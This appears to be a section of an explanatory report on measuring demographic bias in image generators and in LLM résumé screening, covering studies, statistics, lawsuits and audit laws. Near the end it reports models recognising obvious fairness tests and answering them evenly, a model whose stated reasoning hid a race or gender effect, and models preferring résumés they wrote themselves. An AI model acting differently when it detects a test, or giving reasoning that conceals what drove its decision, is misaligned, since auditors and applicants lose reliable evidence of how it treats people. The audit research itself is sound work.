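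If both generators had simply mirrored the pictures on the web, we would expect them to be skewed in the same direction. The difference could come from which pictures each company chose, from later training, or from a service rewriting the user's prompt before passing it on. Balestri tested only the finished products and could not tell which of these caused it.

*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) compares the racial makeup of generated pictures with US census figures for the occupation, surname or place in the prompt. It reports the total variation distance, the share of pictures that would have to show a different group to match the census. Flux Schnell matched the census most closely, at 0.310, just ahead of Google's Imagen-4 Fast at 0.312. Imagen-4 Fast showed too few Black people for every prompt where they make up more than 5% of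 the census population. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, which was furthest from the census, showed too many Asian CEOs and too few Asian nail technicians.

The language of the prompt also affects the skew. *BAFIS* (2026) tested 151 occupations in English and German on several generators, including the older FLUX.1-dev. The share of faces classified as White rose from about 87% with English prompts to about 94% with German ones, although the balance of men and women became more even. An even balance across all occupations can still hide a large skew within individual ones, because male engineers and female nurses offset each other in the total.

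### Clocks at ten past ten

Watch advertisements have shown the hands at 10:10 for decades, and image generators do the same. For *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) asked 52 models for pictures of three clocks without mentioning a time. All three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the pictures, and 72% of all the clocks showed that time. Cazzaniga counted any time from about 10:06 to 10:14 as 10:10, and a clock photographed at a random moment would fall in that range about 1% of the time.

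The 20 current models among the 52 also received requests for particular times: 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20.

| Request | All three clocks right | All three at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|
| No time given | – | 69% |
| Times in digits | 34% | 21% |
| Position of the hands described in words | 30% | 18% |
| The same words plus a drawing of the dials | 75% | 2% |

Two of the 20 models could not use a drawing, so the last row covers 18. Some models wrote the requested time on the dial and left the hands at 10:10. In one pilot-test picture by Seedream 4 4K, the date windows read 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20, while all three pairs of hands showed 10:10.

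Overall, the bias toward 10:10 has not faded in newer models. The older models set all three clocks to 10:10 in 62% of pictures and the current ones in 69%, though each older model made only three pictures. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026), which requested varied times, found 10:10 in 26.2% of pictures from Flux.1, 48.0% from its successor, Flux.2, and 47.0% from Gemini's Nano Banana.

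But image models can avoid this problem. Two versions of GPT 2.5 drew every clock time that Cazzaniga requested, and set only 10 of 54 dials to 10:10 when the prompt didn't specify a time. Flux.2 Pro, Flux.2 Max and MAI Image 2.5 set every dial to 10:10 unless they had a drawing to follow. Ideogram 4.5 rarely defaulted to 10:10, but it never got all three clocks right from written instructions, so a weak default doesn't guarantee that a model will follow instructions.

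AI models read the clocks, and no person has yet checked a random sample of the readings they agreed on. More importantly, nobody in these studies looked at the training pictures. Cazzaniga calls it plausible but untested that the skew comes from the training data. A researcher could test this by reading the clocks in a public training set and comparing them with the output of a generator trained on it. Clocks would be a good test case because people rarely disagree about what time a clock shows.

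### Why 25% and 10% can both be right

With occupations, researchers have made this comparison. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which learned from the English part of LAION-5B, a public collection of captioned web pictures. They chose 62 occupations and made 500 pictures for each occupation with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They then took 500 training pictures per occupation whose captions mentioned it. A program classified the gender of the person in each picture, and they measured amplification as

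$$A=|G-50|-|T-50|$$

where *G* is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and *T* the percentage in the training pictures. The measure is positive if the output is further from an even split than the training set. For engineers, *T* was about 25% and *G* about 10%:

$$A=|10-50|-|25-50|=40-25=15$$

That looks like a large amplification. But the captions were of two sorts. Where the caption stated the person's gender, as in "a female engineer", about 40% of the pictures showed women, and where it didn't, only about 10% did. The prompts didn't state a gender either, so the second figure is the fairer comparison, and with *T* = 10 the amplification is zero. (The overall figure of 25% is what an even mix of the two sorts of caption would give.)

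This happens because people mention gender more often when it is unexpected. In the training set, 68% of captions for female mechanics stated the gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics. In an invented set of 100 pictures of mechanics, 20 of which show women, about 14 of the women and 24 of the men would have captions that state their gender. The remaining captions would describe 6 women and 56 men, so women would make up about 10% of that group, compared with 20% of the whole set. Someone who types "a mechanic" is asking for the kind of picture that goes with these captions without gender words.

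The same word can also refer to different things in captions and prompts. Training captions with the word "president" often refer to the president of a company or a sports team, while the prompt "A photo of the face of a president" produced national leaders. Seshadri and colleagues therefore also compared the output with the 500 training captions most similar in wording to each prompt. The table gives the results for Stable Diffusion 1.4, averaged over occupations and prompts.

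| Training captions used | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| Any that name the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Those without gender words | 8.66 points |
| Those most like the prompt | 6.76 points |
| Those most like the prompt, without gender words | 4.35 points |

About two thirds of the apparent amplification disappears. Using the training captions as prompts reduced the average amplification to 0.68 points. That figure understates the problem, because a prompt that says "female mechanic" almost always produces a woman. For captions without gender words, the average was 2.05 points.

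The remaining 4.35 points could be real amplification or differences in wording that the matching missed. The figure varies by prompt, from 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" to 8.72 for "A portrait photo of". The averages leave out occupations whose skew changed direction, because the formula would count a change from 40% to 60% women as no change.

This is good evidence that Stable Diffusion mostly copied the skew in the relevant captions, at least for gender and occupations. The result is no fairer to women, since a user who asks for an engineer still gets a man nine times out of ten. But it does mean that a data auditor should count the women in those captions, because the 25% figure, though correct for the engineers, poorly predicts what a user will see.

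### 200 million boxes around people

Girrbach and colleagues, whose count linked some groups with crime words, wanted to measure such links between data and models for thousands of words at once. LAION-400M, which is older and smaller than LAION-5B, does not record who is in its pictures, so they added this information themselves. They recovered about 376 million of the pictures, and a detection program drew 277 million boxes around people. After they removed boxes under 30 pixels on a side, 199.9 million boxes remained, in 107.5 million pictures.

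The researchers had three AI models label samples of several million boxes, kept the examples the models agreed on, and trained classifiers on these to label the rest. Two people then checked 648 of the classified pictures. They never marked someone as a man when the classifier had marked that person as a woman, or the reverse, though they sometimes answered "unclear" where the classifier had relied on clothing.

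The race labels were less certain. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.638 between the classifier and the people, and 0.654 between the two people. The classifier thus agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, but the limited agreement between people suggests that the race categories themselves may be hard to apply consistently.

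About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% showed women, with the rest unclear or mixed. The classifier marked over half of the boxes as unclear and about 28% as White, four times the share of the next largest group, Black people. These shares are skewed compared with an equal split or the world's population, but the associations between the people pictured and the words in their captions are more troubling. The researchers collected pictures with any of 63 crime-related words in their captions and compared the people in them with those in the dataset as a whole.

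| Group | Change in share in pictures with crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

An increase of 206% means that people perceived as Middle Eastern had about three times their usual share. The captions describe whole pictures, so the person in the box could be a suspect, a victim or a police officer. The picture-caption pairs don't reliably show which, and a model trained on them could learn to connect the group with crime whatever the person's role.

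The researchers also used pointwise mutual information to measure how strongly each theme was associated with each group. Weapons and the military were among the themes most associated with Middle Eastern men. Several themes for White people were much more general, such as aging and pregnancy.

### What a fit of 60 to 70% means

To connect the data with the models, Girrbach and colleagues took thousands of words for people, such as "sailor" and "client", that each appeared in at least 100 captions. For each word, they calculated the share of women in the training pictures, ignoring pictures that showed both men and women. They then made 100 pictures per word with Stable Diffusion and calculated the share of women in those. CLIP doesn't make pictures, so they measured whether it matched each word more closely with photographs of women or of men.

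They drew the best straight line through the points and reported how well it fitted:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_c (g_c-\hat g_c)^2}{\sum_c (g_c-\bar g)^2}$$

Here *g<sub>c</sub>* is the model's figure for word *c*, *ĝ<sub>c</sub>* is the line's prediction from the training data, and *ḡ* is the average over all words. *R*² was 0.64 for Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 0.63 for version 1.4. For CLIP it ranged from 0.57 to 0.71, depending on which photographs the researchers used. An *R*² of 0.64 means that the line's squared errors total 36% of those from guessing the average for every word.

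The paper's figure of 60–70% for gender bias describes how well the data predict differences between words, not how much of the skew comes from the data. Imagine three occupations with 30%, 50% and 70% women in the training set, for which a model draws 10%, 50% and 90%. A straight line fits these points perfectly, so *R*² is 1. Yet the model has doubled the skew for two of the occupations from 20 to 40 points, and half of that skew is not in the data. Conversely, a model that drew 94% women for every word would be very skewed, but the line would have no differences between words to explain.

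A good fit also doesn't prove cause. Stable Diffusion learned from LAION-5B, not LAION-400M, and the researchers assumed that the two are similar. They probably are, but this means a dataset can predict a model's skew without having produced it, since any large collection of web pictures would have more female nurses than female mechanics. CLIP's text encoder, which learned from data that nobody outside OpenAI can inspect, might have supplied some of the same skew. One of the AI models that helped label the training pictures also labeled the generated ones, so shared mistakes may have improved the fit a little.

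To establish cause, researchers would have to train one model on the original pictures and another on a version in which, say, half the mechanics were women and everything else was unchanged. If the second model drew more female mechanics but the same number of female nurses, the training pictures would be the cause. This is like replacing ImageNet with photographs of places in Deep Dream, except that only one property changes. Training a large generator twice is expensive, which is presumably why most studies report only correlations.

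The line's errors come partly from chance, since 100 pictures give only a rough percentage, and partly from indirect associations, so they don't necessarily mean amplification either. If "welder" often appears in captions with "factory", and factory pictures mostly show men, a model may learn a link that can't be found by counting welders. Letting the line curve raised *R*² by only one to three points, so a more complicated formula based on the same counts would not help much.

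The results for race were inconclusive because too few pictures combined the words with people who weren't White. At the dataset's overall rates, 100 boxes for a word would include about 28 people marked as White, 7 as Black and only a few from most other groups. Two or three more pictures could change a group's share by half. The race labels are also less reliable than the gender labels, which makes any relationship harder to detect. Racial skew may still pass from data to models, but this dataset had too few examples to measure it word by word.

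### Guidance and the number of steps

A finished model can produce different skews depending on how someone runs it. Most diffusion models use guidance, which makes pictures follow the prompt more closely. At each step the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without, and the program exaggerates the difference. In the notation of Roos and colleagues,

$$\tilde s=(1+w)\,s(x\mid y)-w\,s(x\mid\varnothing)$$

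where *s*(*x* | *y*) is the prediction with the prompt *y*, *s*(*x* | ∅) is the prediction without one, and *w* is the strength of the guidance. At *w* = 0 the program uses the ordinary prediction.

In an idealized case, guidance of strength *w* takes the likelihood that a picture fits the prompt and raises it to the power 1 + *w*. Suppose that without a prompt a model draws equal numbers of men and women, and that a picture of a man is three times as likely as a picture of a woman to fit "engineer". Without guidance, the odds are 3 to 1, so 25% of the engineers are women. At *w* = 1 the odds are 9 to 1, or 10% women, and at *w* = 3 they are 81 to 1, or about 1%. Real generators don't follow this rule exactly, because they apply guidance at each step separately rather than to the finished picture.

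Roos and colleagues tested this on small models whose training sets had a known skew. In a set of handwritten digits, each digit usually had its own background color. In a set of faces, most young people were women and most old people were men. The output was less skewed than the training set with weak guidance and few steps, and more skewed with strong guidance.

But stronger guidance doesn't always reinforce what the model learned. In a version with ten digits, 9s usually had a gray background, and gray is roughly the average of all the colors. Guidance pushes pictures away from the average, so the gray backgrounds disappeared at a high setting.

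The number of steps also matters. In one experiment with the digits, changing only this number moved the share with the expected color from 46% to 74%, with little visible change in quality. For Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer", the share of men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% and generally rose with the number of steps. A score for picture quality stopped improving while the skew was still growing, so a user who chose more steps could have gotten fewer women without any gain in quality.

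The researchers hypothesize that large, rough steps cause errors that sometimes push a picture off the most common path. They had no figure for lawyers in the training set, so they could not say whether any of these settings amplified its skew.

These settings can't explain every skew. Rahman and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 at many guidance strengths and found that its lawyers looked mostly male and its librarians mostly female at every setting, while its scientists were close to even. Guidance changed the size of a skew, but in these three cases the direction came from the model. An audit should still state the guidance strength and the number of steps so that readers can compare its percentages with another audit's.

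### Programs that score pictures

Developers also use reward models, programs that score pictures for quality or for how well they fit the prompt. Many were trained on people's choices between generated pictures. Developers use the scores to filter training sets, fine-tune generators, and pick the best of several pictures. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the scores depend on who is in the picture.

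The researchers began with pictures of people from different groups, generated from prompts that didn't mention the group. For example, they looked for starting noise that produced an Asian woman from just the prompt "a photo of a doctor". Then they adjusted the noise step by step to raise the score, leaving the generator and the prompt unchanged.

| Reward model | Non-White people who became White |
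|---|---|
| HPS | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
| CLIP | 36.2% |

White people nearly always stayed White. When the researchers lowered the score, people from other groups mostly kept their appearance, so the change was not just a side effect of altering the noise. With ImageReward, raising the score also turned more than 39% of women into men. With another reward model, PickScore, it increased the share of sexualized pictures by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

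The researchers also scored sets of pictures that differed mainly in the person's race or gender. HPS and ImageReward scored pictures of White people highest even for prompts such as "dishonest", so the high scores weren't limited to flattering prompts. For occupations, the scores tended to be higher for whichever gender holds more of those jobs in the US. Pictures of men still scored higher for quite a few jobs held mostly by women, but the researchers found no job held mostly by men for which pictures of women scored higher.

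Even a simple use of such scores could have a large effect. For example, a generator might draw women as 25% of engineers, and a service might make four pictures and show only the one with the highest score. If pictures of men always scored higher, the user would see a woman only when all four pictures showed women, which would happen 0.4% of the time. Real scores are less one-sided, but choosing pictures this way could still make the results very skewed, even if the generator reproduced its training set exactly.

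The experiment used small open generators, optimized them more strongly for the reward models' scores than a commercial service might, and classified race with a program based on CLIP, one of the reward models under test. Its percentages therefore may not carry over to products such as GPT Image or Gemini, whose makers may use other scores. Part of the skew still comes from data, namely people's judgments about which pictures look better. This is label bias, and an auditor who examined only the captioned pictures would not find it.

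A developer can separate these effects by generating pictures from the same prompts and starting noise after each stage: the original training, any tuning with a reward model, and the final settings. If the share of female engineers falls from 25% after the original training to 10% after tuning, adding pictures of female engineers to the original training set would be the wrong fix. Outsiders can make this comparison only with open models whose earlier versions are also available. With a closed service, they see only the combined result of all the stages.

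## Testing hiring tools when the training data are closed

Amazon's recruiting tool was trained on data from the company's own past applicants, so someone at Amazon could have looked up what the labels meant. Many newer tools send each résumé to a general language model, which was trained on a large amount of web text and then trained further on how to answer. Employers and applicants usually can't inspect that training data, but they can still test what the model does with résumés.

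### What developers disclose

In 2026, developers of the leading commercial models still describe their training data mostly in broad terms, such as public web pages, licensed material and synthetic text. A few research models, such as OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, come with their full training text.

Two laws require somewhat more disclosure. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a European Commission template. They have to name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, measured by the amount of content. For licensed data, a general description is enough. Developers of models already on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to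 post a high-level summary of their datasets. It has to cover the data's sources or owners, rough size, collection period, any cleaning, and whether the data include personal information.

Neither law requires developers to count the people in their data or let anyone search the text. A summary might show that a model learned from a large job site, but not whether its profiles linked women with junior jobs. So nearly all the evidence about these models in hiring comes from output audits.

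### Two résumés with one difference

The usual output audit is the paired-résumé test. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) traces it to a field experiment that the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan published in 2004. They sent employers made-up applications under distinctively White or Black names and compared how many got a callback. With a language model, the test works like this:

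1. Choose the résumés and job postings, and fix the model version, the prompt and the settings.
2. Copy each résumé and change one detail, usually the name.
3. Send each copy in a separate request, so that the model never sees the two side by side.
4. Record the answer, which may be a score, a salary or a yes or no.
5. Repeat with many résumés, jobs and names. Send some requests twice, because a model can answer the same request differently.
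6. Compare the answers within each pair, then average the differences.

A careful auditor also adds two kinds of control pairs. Some differ only in something irrelevant, such as a hobby, to measure how large a gap can arise without any bias. Others contain a planted difference, to check whether the test would detect a real one.

### The impact ratio

When the answer is a yes or no, auditors often report the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Suppose a tool selects 150 of 500 men (30%) and 66 of 300 women (22%). The impact ratio for women is

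$$\frac{66/300}{150/500}=\frac{0.22}{0.30}=0.73$$

The four-fifths rule, from guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. This tool's ratio is below 0.8, but would reach it if the tool selected six more women. A ratio above 0.8 doesn't prove that a tool is fair, and a lower ratio can have a cause other than discrimination.

The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. A gap of 2 percentage points gives a ratio of 0.98 if two groups' selection rates are 92% and 90%, but 0.5 if they are 4% and 2%. A model could therefore look harmless when an employer selects most applicants but fail badly when it selects only a few, even if the gap is the same.

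### Why a small gap needs thousands of pairs

In a small sample, one decision can change an audit's conclusion. If a tool selects 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.67. Selecting one more woman would raise it to 1.

Pairing removes other differences between résumés, but most pairs still add nothing to the measured gap because both applicants get the same answer. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs each. The two résumés in a pair differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or White, and the model had to answer yes or no to a phone interview. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave both applicants the same answer in 94% of pairs. Only the applicant with the White name got a yes in 953 pairs, and only the applicant with the Black name did in 443. The difference of 510 pairs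 out of 24,024 is a gap of 2.12 percentage points.

McNemar's test checks whether such a split could be due to chance:

$$\chi^2=\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

Here *b* and *c* are the two counts of pairs with different answers. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time. The split of 953 to 443 gives 186, which is far too high to attribute to chance. But an auditor with 240 pairs would expect only about 14 with different answers, and a split of 10 to 4 gives 1.8, which is too low to rule out chance.

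An auditor would need about 1,000 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a gap like GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash favored Black names by only 0.37 points, and an auditor would need about 45,000 pairs for the same chance of detecting that gap. An audit of a few hundred résumés may find "no significant bias" only because it was too small.

Testing many groups and models creates the opposite risk of false alarms. An auditor who makes 36 comparisons at the usual 5% level should expect about two, and so needs a stricter threshold. Gao and colleagues' result for Gemini 2.5 Flash is no longer significant after a correction for 14 models.

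### Results that disagree on direction

Older tests mostly found an advantage for White names. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested models that rank résumés by how closely their text matches a job description. According to HR Dive, White-associated names had an advantage 85% of the time and female-associated names 11% of the time, across 550 real résumés. These percentages show how often a group had an advantage, but not how large it was. The models also worked quite differently from a chatbot that answers a question about an applicant.

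In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 made-up résumés from 0 to 100. They assigned names and qualifications at random instead of making pairs of otherwise identical résumés. Compared with White men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher and White women 0.22 points higher, while Black men scored 0.30 points lower.

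An audit by race alone would have missed most of the problem. Averaged over both genders, Black applicants scored only about 0.07 points below White ones, because the higher scores of Black women nearly cancelled the penalty for Black men.

GPT mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so an average drop of 0.3 points out of 100 is what we would see if 6 in 100 résumés fell by five points. If an employer advanced everyone with at least 80 points, about 35% of applicants would pass. Black women would be 1.7 percentage points more likely to pass than similar White men, and Black men 1.4 points less likely. The researchers later extended the test to five models. Their own summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025), reports that all five scored women higher and most scored Black men lower.

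Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo favored White and male names, whereas the 13 models from 2024 or later either favored Black names, by up to 3.01 points, or showed no clear racial gap. Of the 12 later models with results for gender, ten favored women and two showed no clear gap. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, had no detectable gap by race or gender. All but one of these gaps would pass the four-fifths rule. Claude 3 Haiku would fail because it favored women by 5.80 points while accepting only about a quarter of applicants, which gives men an impact ratio of roughly 0.79.

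The evidence for a reversal between generations comes from a single 2023 model, and An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 scored women higher. Results also seem to depend on the task as well as the model. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in twelve versions. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 1% to 3%. The table compares results for two models that appear in several of these studies.

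| Model | Task | Study | Favored gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Score from 0 to 100 | An and colleagues | Women, by 0.45 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Yes or no to an interview | Gao and colleagues | Men, by 1.92 percentage points |
| GPT-4o mini | Yes or no to an interview | Gao and colleagues | Women, by 1.85 percentage points |
| GPT-4o mini | Estimate a salary (White names) | Keita and colleagues | Men, by $899 |

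The studies also used different résumés, names and possibly different versions of each model, so the table can't show that the task caused the disagreement. Still, "GPT-4o mini favors women" is too broad a conclusion to draw from any one of these tests. An employer that used the same model to choose whom to interview and to suggest what to pay them might favor women in the first decision and men in the second.

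### Adding a company and a short list

Most tests use short, artificial prompts. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) began with such prompts, told the models not to discriminate, and found gaps between demographic groups that were close to zero. They then added details an employer might plausibly include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

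Adding details from Meta to the prompt raised the gap in interview rates for Mistral Small 24B from 2 to 11 percentage points in favor of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. These gaps disappeared when the models had to give their reasoning first, but came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. All the gaps favored Black over White applicants and women over men.

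Karvonen and Marks removed the diversity language from Meta's description, an obvious possible cause of the gaps, and the gaps stayed about the same. They could not predict which parts of a prompt would produce a gap, so an employer would have to test its own prompt, and test it again after any change.

In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the signal of race or gender changed. Its reasoning never mentioned either, so reading it would not have revealed the bias.

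### Newer models and obvious tests

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applicants, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four people at a time. After correction for multiple testing, none of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was statistically significant. For hiring decisions, the gap between Black and White names was 0.2 percentage points.

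This is encouraging, particularly because the researchers planted differences to check what their test could detect. It recovered large differences well but small ones only roughly. For hiring rankings, extra data ruled out a penalty for Black names as large as one an earlier study had reported for Asian names. But the result doesn't contradict Karvonen and Marks, because Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, mostly with reasoning turned off, and did not add the company details that had produced the gaps.

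The order of the candidates had at least as much influence as their names. Being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 places in a ranking of four, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest effect of race or ethnicity. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance. Any audit that ranks people should still rotate the order, because otherwise a group that is often listed first will appear to be favored.

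The models also identified obvious tests. When four applications differed in only one detail (the name, a hobby or the neighborhood), the models ranked them equal every time. When asked what such a request was for, they called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. These ties don't show how a model would rank real applicants, whose résumés are never identical. When the researchers varied the quality of the applications and balanced it across groups, the models volunteered that explanation only 2% of the time.

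Even this careful study nearly produced a false result. A reworded prompt seemed to lower Black applicants' scores by 0.32 points on a five-point scale, but the original and reworded prompts had been tested on different applications. When the researchers compared matching applications, the difference shrank to 0.01 points.

### What a name signals

Auditors choose names that people strongly associate with one group. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), for example, uses 320 American first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and gender, from lists that researchers had checked against voter and mortgage records. But a name may also suggest a person's age, income or education, so a difference in how a tool treats two names may not be due to race. Using many names for each group reduces the influence of any single name, but it doesn't reduce the influence of an association that all the names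 share.

A model may also fail to recognize the group that an applicant's details are meant to signal. Keita and colleagues gave each version a name, pronouns and a line about affiliations, then asked four models to identify the group. The models recognized the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time, but the Native American ones only 48% of the time and the White ones 8%. When they failed, they mostly answered that they could not tell. Comparisons with "White" applicants in such a test may therefore be comparisons with applicants whose race the model did not recognize.

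Adding more cues makes it harder to tell which one mattered. In Keita and colleagues' main test, the male versions of the résumés had adjectives such as "decisive" and the female ones had adjectives such as "empathetic". The researchers therefore repeated part of the test on 300 résumés with the same wording for both genders. When four models acted as an ordinary recruiter, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of them. When the models acted as a senior HR expert, this happened in only one. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they explained between a third and three fifths of the original gap, and the descriptive words explained the rest.

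A résumé without a name can still indicate the applicant's race. Karvonen and Marks took anonymous résumés and added membership in the alumni network of either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly White one, such as Georgetown. Some models favored the applicants from historically Black colleges. The colleges may also differ in prestige, but suppressing the models' internal signals for race greatly reduced the gap, which suggests that race played a part.

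Most of these studies cover American groups and names. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) describes the evidence from India as mixed. One study found that models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often, while another changed the names in interview transcripts and found no significant effect of caste, gender or region.

### Résumés written by a model

A paired test keeps the content of the two résumés identical, so it can't detect bias in résumés that a model writes. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, asked GPT-4o mini to write 34,560 résumés for people with male or female names in 54 occupations. The women in these résumés were on average 1.6 years younger than the men and had almost a year less relevant experience.

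When the model then scored the résumés, older applicants got higher scores, and age raised men's scores more than women's. Older men scored highest, but young women scored above young men, so averaging the scores by gender would hide part of the pattern.

Guilbeault and colleagues also found that women look younger than men in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, although US census data show no systematic age difference in the workforce. Nine language models trained on web text also associated women with youth. Web text is therefore a plausible source of the bias in GPT-4o mini, but the researchers could not examine that model's training set.

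Applicants now use language models to write their résumés too, and this can affect their chances. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools were common and had several models write their own versions. Most of the models preferred their own version to the human one, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulations of 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés.

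An audit by race and gender would miss this preference unless the groups used writing tools at different rates. A simple extension of the paired test would find it by keeping the name and facts the same and changing who wrote the text.

### Same gap, different causes

When an auditor changes only the name on a résumé and repeats the test enough times, a consistent gap in the results must come from the model's response to the name. This is strong evidence that the name causes the gap, but only for the model, prompt, résumés and names tested, and it doesn't show why the model responds that way.

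Suppose two models both favor Black names by 2 percentage points (the figures are invented). Model A's web text alone would have produced a 2-point gap in favor of White names, but later training shifted the result by 4 points toward Black names. Model B's web text was neutral, and later training shifted the result by 2 points toward Black names. The audit gives the same figure for both. If model A's developer now corrected the web text and left the later training alone, the gap might double to 4 points, while model B's web text would need no correction.

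Gao and colleagues suggest that later training explains why newer models stopped favoring White names. The explanation fits their results, but they did not test it. As with picture generators, a test would need versions of the same model from before and after that training. In a commercial hiring tool, the vendor's instructions and other software may also affect the output.

### Mobley v. Workday

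The best-known lawsuit over hiring tools shows how hard they are to audit from outside. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells HR software, in 2023. The plaintiffs allege that its screening features discriminated against Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities.

Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that on June 22, 2026, Judge Rita Lin allowed most of the newer claims to proceed. She ruled that California's anti-discrimination law could apply to applicants outside the state because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters there. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday says that the claims are false, that its tools assess only qualifications, and that the tools don't make hiring decisions.

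One surviving claim is that the software rejects people because of "proxy indicators" of disability, such as gaps in their work history. A paired test that only added or removed a mention of disability could miss this. Suppose a tool rejects everyone with a long gap and accepts everyone else, and 10% of applicants without a disability have such a gap, compared with 40% of those with a disability. The selection rates would be 90% and 60%, and the impact ratio 0.67, even though the tool ignores mentions of disability. An auditor would have to vary the gap or compare the outcomes of real applicants.

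Outcomes are useful for testing a hiring tool only if somebody recorded which groups the applicants belonged to. In May 2025 the court provisionally let older applicants join the age claim together, and more than 15,000 have done so. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday asked the court on November 10, 2026 to break up this group and to refuse class status for the other claims. It argued there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of these people. It also said the plaintiffs' expert had not analyzed age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained don't include it.

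Workday also pointed out that the plaintiffs reported the same rejections or silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. It's fair to say that individual rejections happen with or without AI, but this doesn't settle whether the features hurt older applicants' chances. Testing that would require comparing the rejection rates of older and younger applicants at both sets of employers.

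As of December 2026, the court has not decided whether the software discriminated. A hearing on both motions is set for March 9, 2027.

### New York City's audit law

New York City has required audits of some hiring tools since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer may use an automated tool that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool with a ratio of 0.5 can remain in use, although anti-discrimination laws still apply.

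Few employers seem to have published audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers, and the students found 18 reports and 13 notices. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, because some may not use hiring tools, and an employer largely decides for itself whether the law covers its tool.

Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). The article also mentions the state comptroller's December 2025 audit of the law's enforcement. The city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

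Even with full compliance, the required ratios would not address two of the main claims against Workday, because they don't cover age or disability.

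## Correcting the data or the model and checking the result

Developers who want to correct a skew can start with the data by collecting more examples, changing how much the existing ones count, or removing what the model should not use. They can also train the finished model further or rewrite users' requests before the model processes them. These later steps take fewer resources when a large model already exists, but they leave more of what it learned in place.

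### Adding, dropping and repeating examples

Collecting new examples is the only remedy here that adds information about a group, so it is usually worth trying first. It helps when the group is rare in the data and its labels are accurate, as with the smile detector that missed women's smiles. If the group's error rate stays high as more of its examples are added, the problem is probably in the labels or the model's design.

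Adding more data of the same mix does not correct the skew. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained over 150 CLIP models, which match pictures with text. Using more ordinary web data did not reduce the models' skew toward one gender, and training for longer strengthened their associations between gender and occupation.

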